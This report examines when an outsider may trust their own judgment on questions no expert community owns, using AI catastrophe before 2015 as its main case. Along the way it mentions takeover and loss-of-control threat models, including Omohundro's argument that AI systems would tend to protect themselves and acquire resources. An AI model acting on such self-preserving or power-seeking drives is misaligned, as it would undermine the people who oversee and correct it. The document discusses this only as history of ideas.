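# Independent judgment on questions that no expert community owns

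## Why we defer to experts, and what it means for a question to have none

Deference means adopting another person's or group's view because they hold it, without judging the arguments oneself. People do this every day. A patient finishes the antibiotics because the doctor said to, and a driver crosses a bridge without inspecting the welds. Almost nobody who believes that the continents move has seen the measurements. Knowledge in modern societies rests on what the philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, calls a division of cognitive labor. Different people investigate different questions, and the rest of us trust their results.

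Deferring to experts works only if some group of experts is responsible for the question. Most questions have such a group, but a few fall outside every discipline or into the gaps between several. Some writers on AI catastrophe (human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI) have argued that theirs was one of these few, and that careful outsiders could therefore trust their own reasoning. To judge that argument, it helps to know what we gain by deferring to experts when they exist.

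### What makes experts worth deferring to

We defer to experts mostly because doing so gets us more true beliefs. Alex Worsnip explains the reasoning in *Deference to Experts*. A layperson who weighs what the experts say against the rest of the evidence has to assess that evidence, and their assessment is less reliable than the experts' because the experts have background knowledge and training. A perfect reasoner might still give their own assessment a little weight, but real people tend to give it far too much, so some philosophers recommend the simple rule of setting one's own judgment aside and believing what the experts say. Others object that an expert might say something plainly absurd. Worsnip thinks this objection has more force against deferring to a lone expert than to a near-consensus, since well-established science often seems absurd at first.

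Worsnip contrasts defining experts by status, as anyone the public treats as an authority, with defining them by reliability, as people with a record of being right. Status is easy to spot but doesn't guarantee much. Reliability is what we want, but checking it seems to require already knowing the right answers. So in practice we look for signs that a whole community is likely to be reliable, and four of them matter here.

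The first is knowledge of the specific question being asked, which expertise in the wider field may not include. Public health experts know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own. Clinicians show the same gap. *Healthcare providers' beliefs about the health effects of nicotine and electronic cigarettes* (Jonik, Berger and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 598 health workers and trainees at one Pennsylvania medical center. About 26% agreed that nicotine causes most of the cancer that comes from smoking, and 43% agreed with the same claim about cardiovascular disease. Both beliefs are wrong. Nicotine keeps people smoking, but other substances in the smoke cause most of the harm.

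Earlier surveys of American physicians looked worse, with over 80% agreeing that nicotine contributes directly to cancer. Some doctors may have been thinking of cigarettes, so Bover Manderski, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Misperceptions about Nicotine among US Physicians*, randomly gave 926 physicians a question about either "nicotine" or "nicotine, on its own". Jonik and colleagues cite 82% agreement about cancer for the "on its own" wording, so ambiguity can't explain much of the error. (Their own figure may be lower partly because their survey used a stronger claim, that nicotine causes *most* of the cancer.) Tobacco researchers do know better, though even they are still studying the long-term effects of pure nicotine. Expertise is specific to particular questions, so a doctor can be an excellent person to ask about cigarettes and a poor one to ask about nicotine patches.

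Mutual criticism is another reason to defer to experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, the founders of the Royal Society of London, in 1660, wanted to highlight the importance of multiple observers in establishing facts. But having many observers isn't enough. If ninety-nine experts merely repeat the hundredth, their agreement is worth one opinion. A consensus is impressive when its members check each other's work before passing it on, and Worsnip notes that real experts do at least some of this.

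A community also needs feedback from the world. Daniel Kahneman, known for cataloguing errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, whose tradition was more impressed by professional intuition, spent years trying to find out where they disagreed. They concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They make explicit predictions and find out within days how those turned out. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) ranks them among the best calibrated of the professions studied. When forecasters call something 70% likely, it happens about 70% of the time. They also know that their skill runs out roughly a week ahead.

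The last factor is rewards for being right, which are easy to confuse with feedback, though people can get feedback without being rewarded for accuracy. In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist Robin Hanson noted that television stations don't usually choose their weather forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters still learn, because they see the next day's weather. Hanson argued that academics who make forecasts gain much more from showing mastery of difficult tools than from being correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, bases much of the case for trusting one's own reasoning on such failures to reward accuracy.

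In this report, a *responsible expert community* is a group whose members study a question, criticize each other's answers, and gain or lose standing depending on whether those answers are right. An *unowned question* has no such community, though nearby fields may bear on parts of it. Both are matters of degree, and many respectable disciplines would score poorly on at least one of these conditions.

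Experts can own a question without agreeing on the answer, as economists do with the effect of the minimum wage on employment. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whose argument Worsnip recounts, thinks a layperson who finds the experts split should suspend judgment. If people who spend their careers on a problem can't settle it with the available evidence, the problem is probably very hard, and an amateur has even less chance. This inference depends on experts having tried, so the lack of an answer is much weaker evidence of difficulty when nobody has.

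### Peers and modesty

The opinions of *epistemic peers* count as well as those of experts. A peer is someone about as likely as you to be right on a given question, and a superior is someone more likely to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors that affect this, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. Peers can differ on these factors as long as the differences roughly cancel out. In the standard example, from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out what each diner owes on a restaurant check, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen concludes that each should now think the two answers are about equally likely. This doesn't mean believing the answer is $44, which neither of them calculated. One friend could discount the other's answer because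 she'd had too much wine, but not just because it differs from his own. *Epistemic modesty* extends this attitude to nearly everything. It holds that your final belief should follow the weighted opinion of peers and experts, with little extra weight for your own reasoning.

Not every philosopher accepts even the restaurant verdict as a general rule. Peter van Inwagen has suggested that a person may hold firm because they have some insight they can't put into words. The usual reply is that the other person may have such an insight too.

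For an unowned question the problem is more practical. There are no experts to include in the average, and it's often hard to tell who our peers are. Other people's opinions still matter, because a lack of experts doesn't make everyone else less reliable than we are. In most real disagreements we have little idea how we compare with the other person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that such cases plausibly call for the same response as disagreement with a known peer.

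### Three ways for a question to have no owner

Sometimes nobody has studied the question at all. Doctors judge whether menstrual bleeding is dangerously heavy partly by asking how many pads or tampons a patient soaks through, which requires knowing how much blood the products hold. In *Red blood cell capacity of modern menstrual products* (2023), DeLoughery, Colwill and colleagues reported finding no study that had compared the products then on sale using blood. Only tampons had an industry testing standard, and manufacturers of other products might test with water or saline. So the researchers tested 21 products, once each, with two units of expired red blood cells from a hospital laboratory.

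Most of the products held less than their manufacturers stated. One menstrual disc held 80 milliliters, about the amount that doctors consider excessive for a whole cycle, while the three pairs of period underwear held between one and three. Each product was tested only once, which is weak evidence about any one brand, and the test used blood cells from a bag rather than menstrual blood. Still, the experiment was cheap and there were plenty of gynecologists, so the question had gone unanswered for some reason other than difficulty.

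Political forecasting is nearly the reverse, because many people offer answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked about 280 experts, among them economists, intelligence analysts and journalists, to predict events such as elections, wars and changes in inflation. They made about 28,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. A producer will still tend to choose a guest who is certain of a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who thinks things will probably stay as they are, and few viewers will remember who predicted the coup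 if it never happens.

To a layperson, this question seems to belong to an expert community, because the people answering it have doctorates and get airtime. They are knowledgeable, and Tetlock credits them with asking good questions and imagining possible futures. But they face few consequences when their forecasts are wrong.

Bad incentives don't explain the whole failure. The economist John Cochrane, also replying to Gardner and Tetlock, argued that many economic events are unforecastable by nature. If anyone could reliably tell that the stock market would rise tomorrow, buyers would push it up today. To the extent Cochrane is right, better incentives wouldn't have helped the experts much, and an outsider who notices the bad incentives won't forecast any better.

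A question can also fall between fields that are each doing well. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. After a British Academy forum on the question, Besley and Hennessy (2009) replied to her in *The Global Financial Crisis* that many people had warned of trouble, although nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. One major British bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers. But most of the calculations covered "slices of financial activity", and the dangers built up in the connections between them, "over which no single authority had jurisdiction". Someone who consulted a good expert on each slice could have received an honest, competent assurance every time that it looked fine, and still have reached the wrong conclusion about the whole.

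The letter deserves a little suspicion, because the forum's participants included officials from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator. A diagnosis in which everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly suited them, though the letter also accuses bankers of hubris and politicians of being charmed by the market. Even so, the gap it describes is a real kind of gap, and more expertise of the same sort wouldn't have closed it.

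Finding that no expert community owns a question doesn't tell us how to answer it, because these cases call for different remedies. The blood question required someone to take measurements. With pundits, it helps to have a record of their past forecasts and to give less weight to pundits without one. Plenty of measurements of the banking system already existed, but someone needed to put them together.

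### The case of AI, as it looked in 2012

A person in 2012 might have come across the claim that advanced AI could end human civilization. A few people were making it, most of them outside university AI departments. Some were obviously intelligent, but so are many people with strange theories. The natural next step would have been to ask the experts, but AI researchers spent their days getting programs to work, and no department anywhere seemed to have the job of checking whether the claim was true.

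On that first impression, the question resembles all three earlier cases. Hardly anyone studies it directly. Anyone can give an opinion on it at little risk, because a forecast about machines that might be decades away can't be scored for decades. Parts of it seem to belong to computer science, economics and philosophy, but nobody is responsible for the whole. Forecasters also can't learn from repeated attempts, because civilization can end only once.

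Our reader is now drawn to two conclusions that rest on unchecked assumptions. One is that the danger isn't serious, because the experts would have said so if it were. This assumes that somebody competent has looked. Our reader is also drawn to think that, since there are no experts, their own reading of the arguments is as good as anybody's, which assumes that their reading is any good.

### Permission to do what?

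A *license* here means a good reason to rely on one's own judgment. It matters a lot what the license is for, because a reason that justifies looking into a question may be far too weak to justify believing an answer, and acting on an answer has its own standard.

Investigating is the easiest step to justify. If nobody has checked, then checking is less likely to duplicate someone's work, and it might require only two bags of expired blood. The investigator doesn't have to think they are right about anything yet, and a bad guess mostly wastes time.

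To be entitled to a belief, a person also needs grounds for thinking that their own reasoning is reliable on the question, and the absence of experts doesn't supply any. Discussing untrained people who try to read raw climate data, Worsnip argues that below some threshold of competence, adding one's own judgment only makes things worse, and that it isn't irrational to decline to draw conclusions from evidence one can't evaluate. That holds whether or not anyone else can evaluate the evidence, and suspending judgment is always an option.

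Someone who suspends judgment still has to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a doctor whose colleagues can't tell whether a patient would do better with surgery or with continued medication. The doctor can reasonably suspend judgment about which is best, but the patient stays on medication while the doctor deliberates. Whether it is reasonable to act on a claim therefore depends on the stakes, the drawbacks of the alternatives, and how likely the claim is, which is why people buy smoke alarms without believing that their house will burn down.

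Conversely, a person might be justifiably confident of some danger but not justified in imposing large burdens on others to prevent it, because that also depends on how to weigh one harm against another. In one of Worsnip's examples, an epidemiologist who knows exactly how a virus spreads has no special authority on how much loneliness is worth accepting for a lower infection rate.

So the reader in 2012 could spend a month on the arguments about AI, remain undecided, and still sensibly give some money to people working on the problem. They could also keep the money, and either way they would have acted on the question, even if they never made up their mind.

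## The argument that deference fails where no one is rewarded for being right

The reader in 2012 could look into AI risk, and even give money, without settling on an answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to justify more than that. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that whether you should expect to do something unusually well depends on whether the people who would normally do it have good reasons to get it right. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2017), called the book, among other things, "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". Robin Hanson, who used to share a blog with Yudkowsky, described him in *Why Be Contrarian?* as even more of a contrarian than Hanson himself. The argument can suit Yudkowsky and still be sound, so it is worth examining.

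Yudkowsky doesn't set it out as a list, but it comes to something like this:

1. People reliably find accurate answers when being right pays, and when anyone who spots a mistake can gain by correcting it.
2. On some questions being right doesn't pay, or nobody outside can correct the mistake.
3. So on those questions, the authorities' opinion (or their lack of one) is weak evidence.
4. A careful outsider can tell which questions these are.
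5. A careful outsider can also reason about them well enough to do better than the authorities.
6. So on those questions, a careful outsider should trust their own reasoning.

The claims about institutions hold up fairly well. The claims about the outsider have much less behind them.

### Why a stock price deserves trust

In an old joke, one economist spots a $20 bill on the street and another tells him it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. Yudkowsky retells it in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, and adds that you should pick up the bill if the street is quiet, but that a bill that has been lying for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down.

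Stock prices are like the floor of Grand Central. Trading firms offer millions of dollars to people with physics doctorates, and pay them far more if they outperform. The traders find out quickly how they did. Anyone who notices that a share is slightly too cheap can buy it, which makes them money and also pushes the price toward the right value, and nobody has the power to veto the trade. So if Yudkowsky thinks he sees a mistake in the price of a large company's shares, he concludes that the mistake is probably his own. (He means heavily traded shares, compared with each other, over a few months. He's less sure that stocks as a whole are sensibly priced against bonds.)

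Economists call a price like this *efficient*, meaning you can't predict, on average, which way it will move next. An efficient price can still turn out badly wrong, because a company can do worse than anyone had reason to expect. Efficiency also depends on who is predicting. A price may be efficient for you and your uncle but not for an insider who has seen next month's accounts.

Having money at stake isn't enough to make people accurate. A startup called Color Labs, which let people share photos with others nearby, raised $41 million, including $20 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia. Users of the online forum Hacker News predicted that it would fail. It did, and the team sold itself to Apple for $7 million. Sequoia had a strong financial incentive to value the company correctly. But the skeptics couldn't bet against it, because nobody can short-sell a startup (borrow its shares,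 sell them, and buy them back later for less), so their opinion never affected the price.

Money isn't always necessary, since weather forecasters learn well from feedback alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017) that theoretical computer science has many well-defined problems that a total outsider can get credit for solving. So the claim about rewards should be amended to say that people also have to find out who was right, and that those who know better need some way to correct the rest.

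### Inexploitable and inadequate

Yudkowsky calls the market in Color Labs shares inefficient but *inexploitable*. The price was predictably too high, but no bystander could profit from knowing this. House prices can stay too high for the same reason. Houses that are obviously too cheap are rarer, because anyone with enough money can buy one.

*Adequacy* is his term for how well a part of society achieves a given aim, such as finding true answers, given its incentives. He illustrates it with a toy model of academia in which researchers will take up any project that promises at least two citations per day of work, and funders want prestige. Suppose a project would save many lives cheaply but bring few citations and little prestige. One selfless researcher can't do it, because no funder will pay for it, and one selfless funder can't find a qualified person to hire. Everyone involved might wish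 that somebody would do it. The model is highly simplified, and we would need evidence to know how closely real disciplines resemble it. But it does show how an important idea could go unchecked for decades without anybody having decided that it was wrong.

Yudkowsky's most personal example of this is his wife's severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. An hour a day in front of a lightbox hadn't helped, but a stay in sunny Chile had, so he wondered whether she needed much more light. He searched for studies that had tried this and found none. As he tells it in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he then spent about $600 on LED bulbs and strung up 130 of them at home. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

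Yudkowsky's experiment was much like that of the researchers who poured blood onto menstrual pads because nobody else seemed to have done it. The lack of studies gave him a reason to try the bulbs, but his reason to believe in them came from the result. That evidence is weak because it comes from one patient with no comparison group. He wrote that he'd be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people.

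### The Bank of Japan

The book's best-known example concerns experts who had studied the question and, in Yudkowsky's view, got it wrong. He had remarked in a draft paper that Japan's central bank was creating far too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could claim to know this. Japan had an aging population, few women in paid work and a lot of regulation, and any of these might explain its slump. The people running the Bank of Japan were also presumably experienced economists, which Yudkowsky wasn't.

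He answered by pointing to incentives. Nobody pays the bank's governors a bonus when the economy grows. Nobody else controls the Japanese money supply, so a trader who understands the mistake can't fix it. The trader can't profit by betting against Japanese shares either, because other traders also understand the mistake and have already pushed the price down. A very expensive error could therefore last for years without giving traders a way to profit from it.

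Yudkowsky says it would be no surprise if the governors were competent, and not much of a surprise if they weren't. Thinking about incentives only removed his reason to assume that they must be right. To conclude that they were wrong, he relied on economics bloggers, particularly Scott Sumner. He had seen some of these bloggers make good predictions, and he could follow their reasoning.

In 2013 the Bank of Japan, under a new governor and heavy pressure from the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, changed course and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3% in real terms, and he took this as confirmation of his view.

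The official data don't support his claim. Matthew Barnett checked them in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) and found that output hadn't been falling before 2013, apart from the drop during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett saw no significant change in the trend. The bank also failed to produce lasting inflation at its 2% target, at least until 2022. Barnett doesn't conclude that creating more money was a bad idea, but Kumakura, in *Japan's Monetary Policy Misadventure*, thinks the program was misconceived, partly because Japan's deflation had been small and some of it was a statistical artifact.

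In the new policy's favor, Japan's growth per person of working age was 2.4% a year between late 2012 and mid-2015, compared with 1.8% in the United States, although total output was still below what forecasters had expected before the policy. One could also argue that Japan never really tried what Yudkowsky recommended, since inflation never rose properly. That might save the recommendation, but if nobody tested the policy, its success can't show that an outsider knew better than the central bank.

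Even if Yudkowsky was right about Japan, the case is a poor guide to questions that nobody owns. He chose between groups of economists rather than working out Japanese monetary policy for himself, and the group he chose had Nobel laureates and former Japanese governments on its side. He says this is far easier than making an original contribution, and compares it to picking which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometer race. On an unowned question there may be no expert positions to choose between, in which case the outsider has to work out an answer alone.

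### Noticing when experts are unreliable

Even if experts often face bad incentives, an outsider still has to recognize when those incentives matter, and bad incentives are suspiciously easy to find. Yudkowsky warns that someone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can make up a story of institutional failure about almost anything.

Yudkowsky has done this himself. After reading attacks on string theory, he got the impression that modern theoretical physics might not be solid enough to predict a new kind of particle. By then, experiments had ruled out 90% of the possible masses for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had long expected to find. He bet $25 at even odds that they would never find it. They found it in the remaining 10%. The attacks on string theory were a bad guide to whether physicists were right about the Higgs.

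Another of his stories is about dandruff. A dermatologist had diagnosed eczema and prescribed a steroid cream that didn't cure it. Eight years later Yudkowsky worked out from the internet that the likely cause was a fungus, and learned that a shampoo with 2% ketoconazole was much more effective than the 1% version sold over the counter in America. He ordered the stronger one from Thailand, and it worked. But a reader with the same complaint replied that their own doctor had run a hand through their hair, diagnosed a fungal infection and prescribed the 2% shampoo, which they picked up at the pharmacy. Yudkowsky might have done just as well by seeing a different doctor, without having to outdo American medicine.

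He concludes that doctors vary a lot, so he should check each time and learn from the results. That is sensible when there are results to learn from. He could see whether the white specks on his shoulder had gone, and when he lost his bet on the Higgs boson he raised his opinion of physicists. Someone who judges that AI researchers have bad incentives for thinking about human extinction gets no such correction. They might be good at spotting unreliable experts, but they must have learned that skill on other questions and can only hope it carries over.

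### AI, and an institute outside academia

*Inadequacy and Modesty* also applies the argument explicitly to AI. Yudkowsky recalls "the dark days before 2015", when people put plenty of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment, the work of designing AI systems whose goals remain safe as they grow more capable. He asks whether he should have inferred at the time that there was no productive work to do on alignment, since otherwise academics would already have been doing it. He clearly thinks not. (Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, has likewise remarked that his topic has no field of experts.)

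Yudkowsky published this in 2017, so it tells us how he defended his choice afterwards, which may not be how he reasoned when he made it. If academics had little to gain from working on alignment, their lack of interest is some evidence that there was useful research to do, because the easy discoveries might still have been there. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument therefore gives a decent reason to investigate, but believing that a catastrophe was likely requires arguments about AI itself.

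During a visit to Europe, several people asked Yudkowsky why he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, thought they could outdo academia. He replied that MIRI relied on individual donations, so its researchers could spend years on a risky problem without publishing regularly. They would fall behind others competing for space in the best journals, but MIRI had accepted this. He felt that his listeners heard a boast about being smarter than academics, when he had meant to make a point about incentives.

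His reply reasonably explains why MIRI might work on problems that universities neglect, but it does little to explain why MIRI would solve them. Not having to publish in journals gives researchers time, but it also takes away some of the people who would have told them about their mistakes. The people who judge academic grants at least know the subject, and most donors don't. Donations also create their own incentives, because people who give money out of fear of AI might well stop if MIRI concluded that there was little to fear.

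A commenter on Aaronson's review made a similar complaint, that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own. Aaronson replied that the world is full of people who see themselves as the only disinterested truth-seeker. He thought the interesting ones are right about that in a few cases, which makes them worth listening to, especially if you can predict from the topic when they'll be right. That's a good reason to hear someone out, but it doesn't settle whether AI is one of the topics on which Yudkowsky is right.

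### Missing experts and mistaken experts

Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, wrote one of the most thorough replies in 2017. He defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, in which your own conviction almost never counts for more than one other peer's.

Lewis separates two things that Yudkowsky's argument tends to conflate. One is a surprising *absence* of expertise, where an important topic ought to have experts but doesn't, as with the bulbs. The other is a surprising *error*, where experts exist but something about how they work leads them away from the truth, as was supposed to be the case with the Bank of Japan.

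Lewis's example of absence is nicotine, which most public health experts know little about. But a few people in neighboring fields do understand it, and an outsider would have to work hard to catch up with them. So an outsider who discovers that the obvious experts don't know a subject should look for the people who do before trusting their own reading.

Lewis's example of error comes from the philosophy of free will. Philosophers who believe in God are much more likely to reject compatibilism, the view that we could have free will even if the laws of nature determined everything we do. A confident atheist might therefore discount the believers and side with the compatibilists. Lewis points out that the remaining philosophers are still far from agreeing, so the atheist shouldn't be very confident in compatibilism.

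He also thinks bad incentives rarely make experts worse than useless. A drug company wants favorable results whether or not its drug works, but they are easier to get if the drug works. Ignoring the experts helps only if you have some advantage over them, and knowing that their incentives are bad may not give you one. The political experts Tetlock studied were poor forecasters, for example, but only amateurs who forecast better would gain by ignoring them. If ideology distorts professional economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too.

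Lewis's reply works best when the remaining experts have studied the question, as tobacco researchers had studied nicotine. An AI researcher in 2012 knew a lot about how AI programs worked, but may never have thought seriously about what would happen if one became much more intelligent than its makers. That researcher's opinion would have been a guess, though one informed by better background knowledge than most people had. An outsider who had spent six months on the arguments might have understood the question better, or might have spent that time elaborating a mistake that the researcher would have spotted at once.

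Lewis tried to estimate how much healthy life a doctor saves over a career, a question that no expert community owned. He thought he might be the world's leading expert on it, because nobody else had really looked. He still checked his answer against the view, common among experts on nearby questions, that medicine has played only a minor part in making people healthier, and was reassured that the two were consistent. Then he asked whether equally reasonable people would accept his methods. He suspected that an expert in those methods could do the job better, and that many reasonable people would distrust the methods even then, so he became less confident than his own analysis suggested.

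Lewis is still happy for people to investigate an unpopular idea as if it were true while believing that it probably isn't. He even counted AI as the one big win for Yudkowsky's intellectual circle, though he saw few others.

### How much changes when the experts go

Even if the argument from incentives discredits the experts, it doesn't improve the outsider's own reasoning. If you find out that your doctor bought their diploma online, you have lost a reason to believe the diagnosis, but you don't know any more medicine than you did before.

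According to a 2017 *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor, people who claim to detect failing institutions should have decent evidence that they are above average in the relevant skills. The reviewer thought plenty of people could meet this standard. Yudkowsky doesn't think outsiders can beat the experts at will, since he expects even a capable person to make very few original advances on what their civilization knows.

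A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference the experts make. Suppose you are estimating the probability of some catastrophe. Your prior, before you look at the arguments, is 1%, and the experts also say 1%. You then study the arguments yourself and arrive at 50%. Assume each of these estimates has a random error, independent of the others. An estimate's *precision* is one divided by the variance of its error, so a higher precision means the error tends to be smaller. The prior and your own estimate each have a precision of 1, and the experts' estimate has a precision of 4, so their typical error is half the size of yours.

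To combine the estimates, first turn each probability into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For 1% this is about −4.6, and for 50% it is 0. Then take the average, weighted by precision:

(1 × −4.6 + 4 × −4.6 + 1 × 0) / 6 ≈ −3.8

Converted back into a probability, that's about 2%. Now suppose there were never any experts:

(1 × −4.6 + 1 × 0) / 2 ≈ −2.3

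This comes to about 9%. Removing the experts more than quadruples the answer, so Yudkowsky is right that their absence matters. But the answer is still far below 50%, which you would reach only by also discarding your prior or by treating your own reasoning as practically infallible.

The result depends heavily on how precise you think you are:

| Precision of your own estimate | Answer with experts | Answer without experts |
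|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |

A reader whose typical error is twice as large as we first assumed (a precision of 0.25) barely moves from 1%, whether or not any experts exist. A reader gets to 29% if they reason as well as the missing experts would have. If Lewis's leftover experts also say 1%, with a precision of 1, the original 9% falls to 4.5%. The prior also matters, because someone who started at 10% would end up at 25% without any experts.

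The weak point is the left-hand column, because you have to estimate your own precision, and people who overrate their reasoning will write down the largest numbers. The errors probably aren't independent, either. Someone who learned about AI risk from a persuasive essay may have picked up its mistakes, and asking three friends who read the same essay won't cancel them out. The errors also may not average out to zero, since people who find an argument convincing are more likely to keep reading about it. And the calculation treats the absence of experts as no information, although it might be informative.

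Averaging can also be too cautious. The software developer Hal Finney gave an example in which two people each see one of two tossed coins, and both coins have landed heads. Each person, having seen one head, reports a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but the right answer given both reports is 100%, because anyone who had seen a tail would have reported zero. Averaging suits people who are making noisy guesses from the same evidence, but here each person knew something the other didn't. So an outsider who has found a relevant fact that nobody else has taken into account may be entitled to move much further than the table suggests, provided they have checked that the fact is new.

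## Checking whether anyone owns the question, with AI catastrophe before 2015 as the case

An outsider who thinks they have found a neglected question should first suspect that they haven't searched properly. Experts may have answered it decades ago using different words, or in a report that few people read. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers published an opinion on whether people might lose control of AI. Some members of Yudkowsky's online circle, who cared about the subject more than almost anyone, missed it at the time and only found out from another website.

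Five questions make a reasonable audit:

- Have people studied the question under another name?
- Does anyone earn a living by answering it?
- Would a wrong answer embarrass anyone?
- Do people publish answers where others will criticize them?
- Has a professional body given an opinion?

A yes or no to any one of these questions doesn't prove much. Pundits earn a living from political forecasts, but their wrong forecasts rarely embarrass them, and a professional body can give an opinion without having done much work. A no can also mislead, since somebody who asked only family doctors about nicotine might conclude that nobody understood it. For AI catastrophe before 2015, the answer to most of the questions is "a little".

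### Under other names

The worry is older than the field of AI. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control. They say academics wrote little about the worry for many years afterwards.

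A few people wrote about the danger decades before 2015. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published an article in *Science* about the moral and technical consequences of automation. He argued that if we give a machine a purpose and can't interfere once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose is the one we really want. In a paper a few years later, the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good described what he called an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that was better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on. Good mentioned that the human race might become redundant, but he spent most of the paper on how someone might build such a machine.

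Later writers approached the subject from several directions. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to stop a software agent from doing harm while carrying out an order, and borrowed their title from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers prevented it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion step by step in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which later published more than twenty replies. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of proposals for dealing with catastrophic AI risk appeared in a physics journal.

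There was also a small field called machine ethics, which studied how to make machines behave morally. Wallach and Allen worked in this field and wrote about the 2009 panel in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Machine ethics covers only part of the question of AI catastrophe, because knowing exactly how a robot ought to behave doesn't tell you whether people would keep control of one much smarter than they were.

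So our reader in 2012 could have found serious arguments in print, and starting from scratch would have been foolish. But the arguments were scattered across mathematics, computer science and philosophy, and a reader who followed the work in one field might never have come across the arguments in the others.

### A villa on Lake Como

AI researchers came close to taking responsibility for the question in June 1972, when ten men met for five days at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, had organized the meeting with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. All of the men worked on machine intelligence or in related industries except the director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie had invited as a "lay assessor".

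Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from unpublished papers. The group's list of risks included losing control because people could not understand complex systems, new tools for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. John McCarthy thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but said it was "too early to speculate". The group decided to wait. They all signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and made no commitments.

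Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to organize another conference for 1974, then 1975, then 1976, but he couldn't get enough money or participants.

Powell thinks the claim that it was too early was disingenuous, and that the researchers were partly protecting their funding. The applied mathematician James Lighthill was then writing a report for the British government that would criticize Michie's work. As the threat grew, Michie's agenda expanded from the dangers of AI to include its benefits. The timing suggests Powell may be right about Michie, but it's weak evidence about what the other nine were thinking. McCarthy seems to have sincerely believed that AI would help people make better decisions about AI.

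Michie also polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field (*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, 1973). Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Similar concern among half the engineers on a bridge project would have led to an inspection, but nobody seems to have followed up this poll.

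### Money and reputations

In 2014, almost all the work on AI safety took place at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Together they spent $1.75 million on it, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which would have paid for about 17 researchers if each cost $100,000 a year. AI Impacts also collected figures showing that the US National Science Foundation alone spent $184.87 million that year on its program for information and intelligent systems, about a hundred times as much.

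So a few people did earn a living from the question. But much of their work was on how to make advanced AI safe rather than whether it would be dangerous, and people who thought the idea was silly were unlikely to apply for the jobs.

Nobody could score the forecasts for decades, so a wrong answer was unlikely to embarrass anyone. This protected the professors who dismissed the worry as well as people at MIRI, who could always say that the catastrophe hadn't happened yet.

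Academics who took the idea seriously could lose standing with their colleagues right away. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had written off people who worked on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, another AI researcher, compared this attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

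Some researchers also thought that public alarm could hurt the field. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yoshua Bengio, who led a machine learning laboratory in Montreal, said that people in his field worried about "fear-mongering", which could confuse the public and put off investors and students. That was a reasonable concern if the claims about AI catastrophe were false, as Bengio evidently thought. But investors would have been just as nervous if the claims were true, so the concern gave researchers no reason to find out whether they were.

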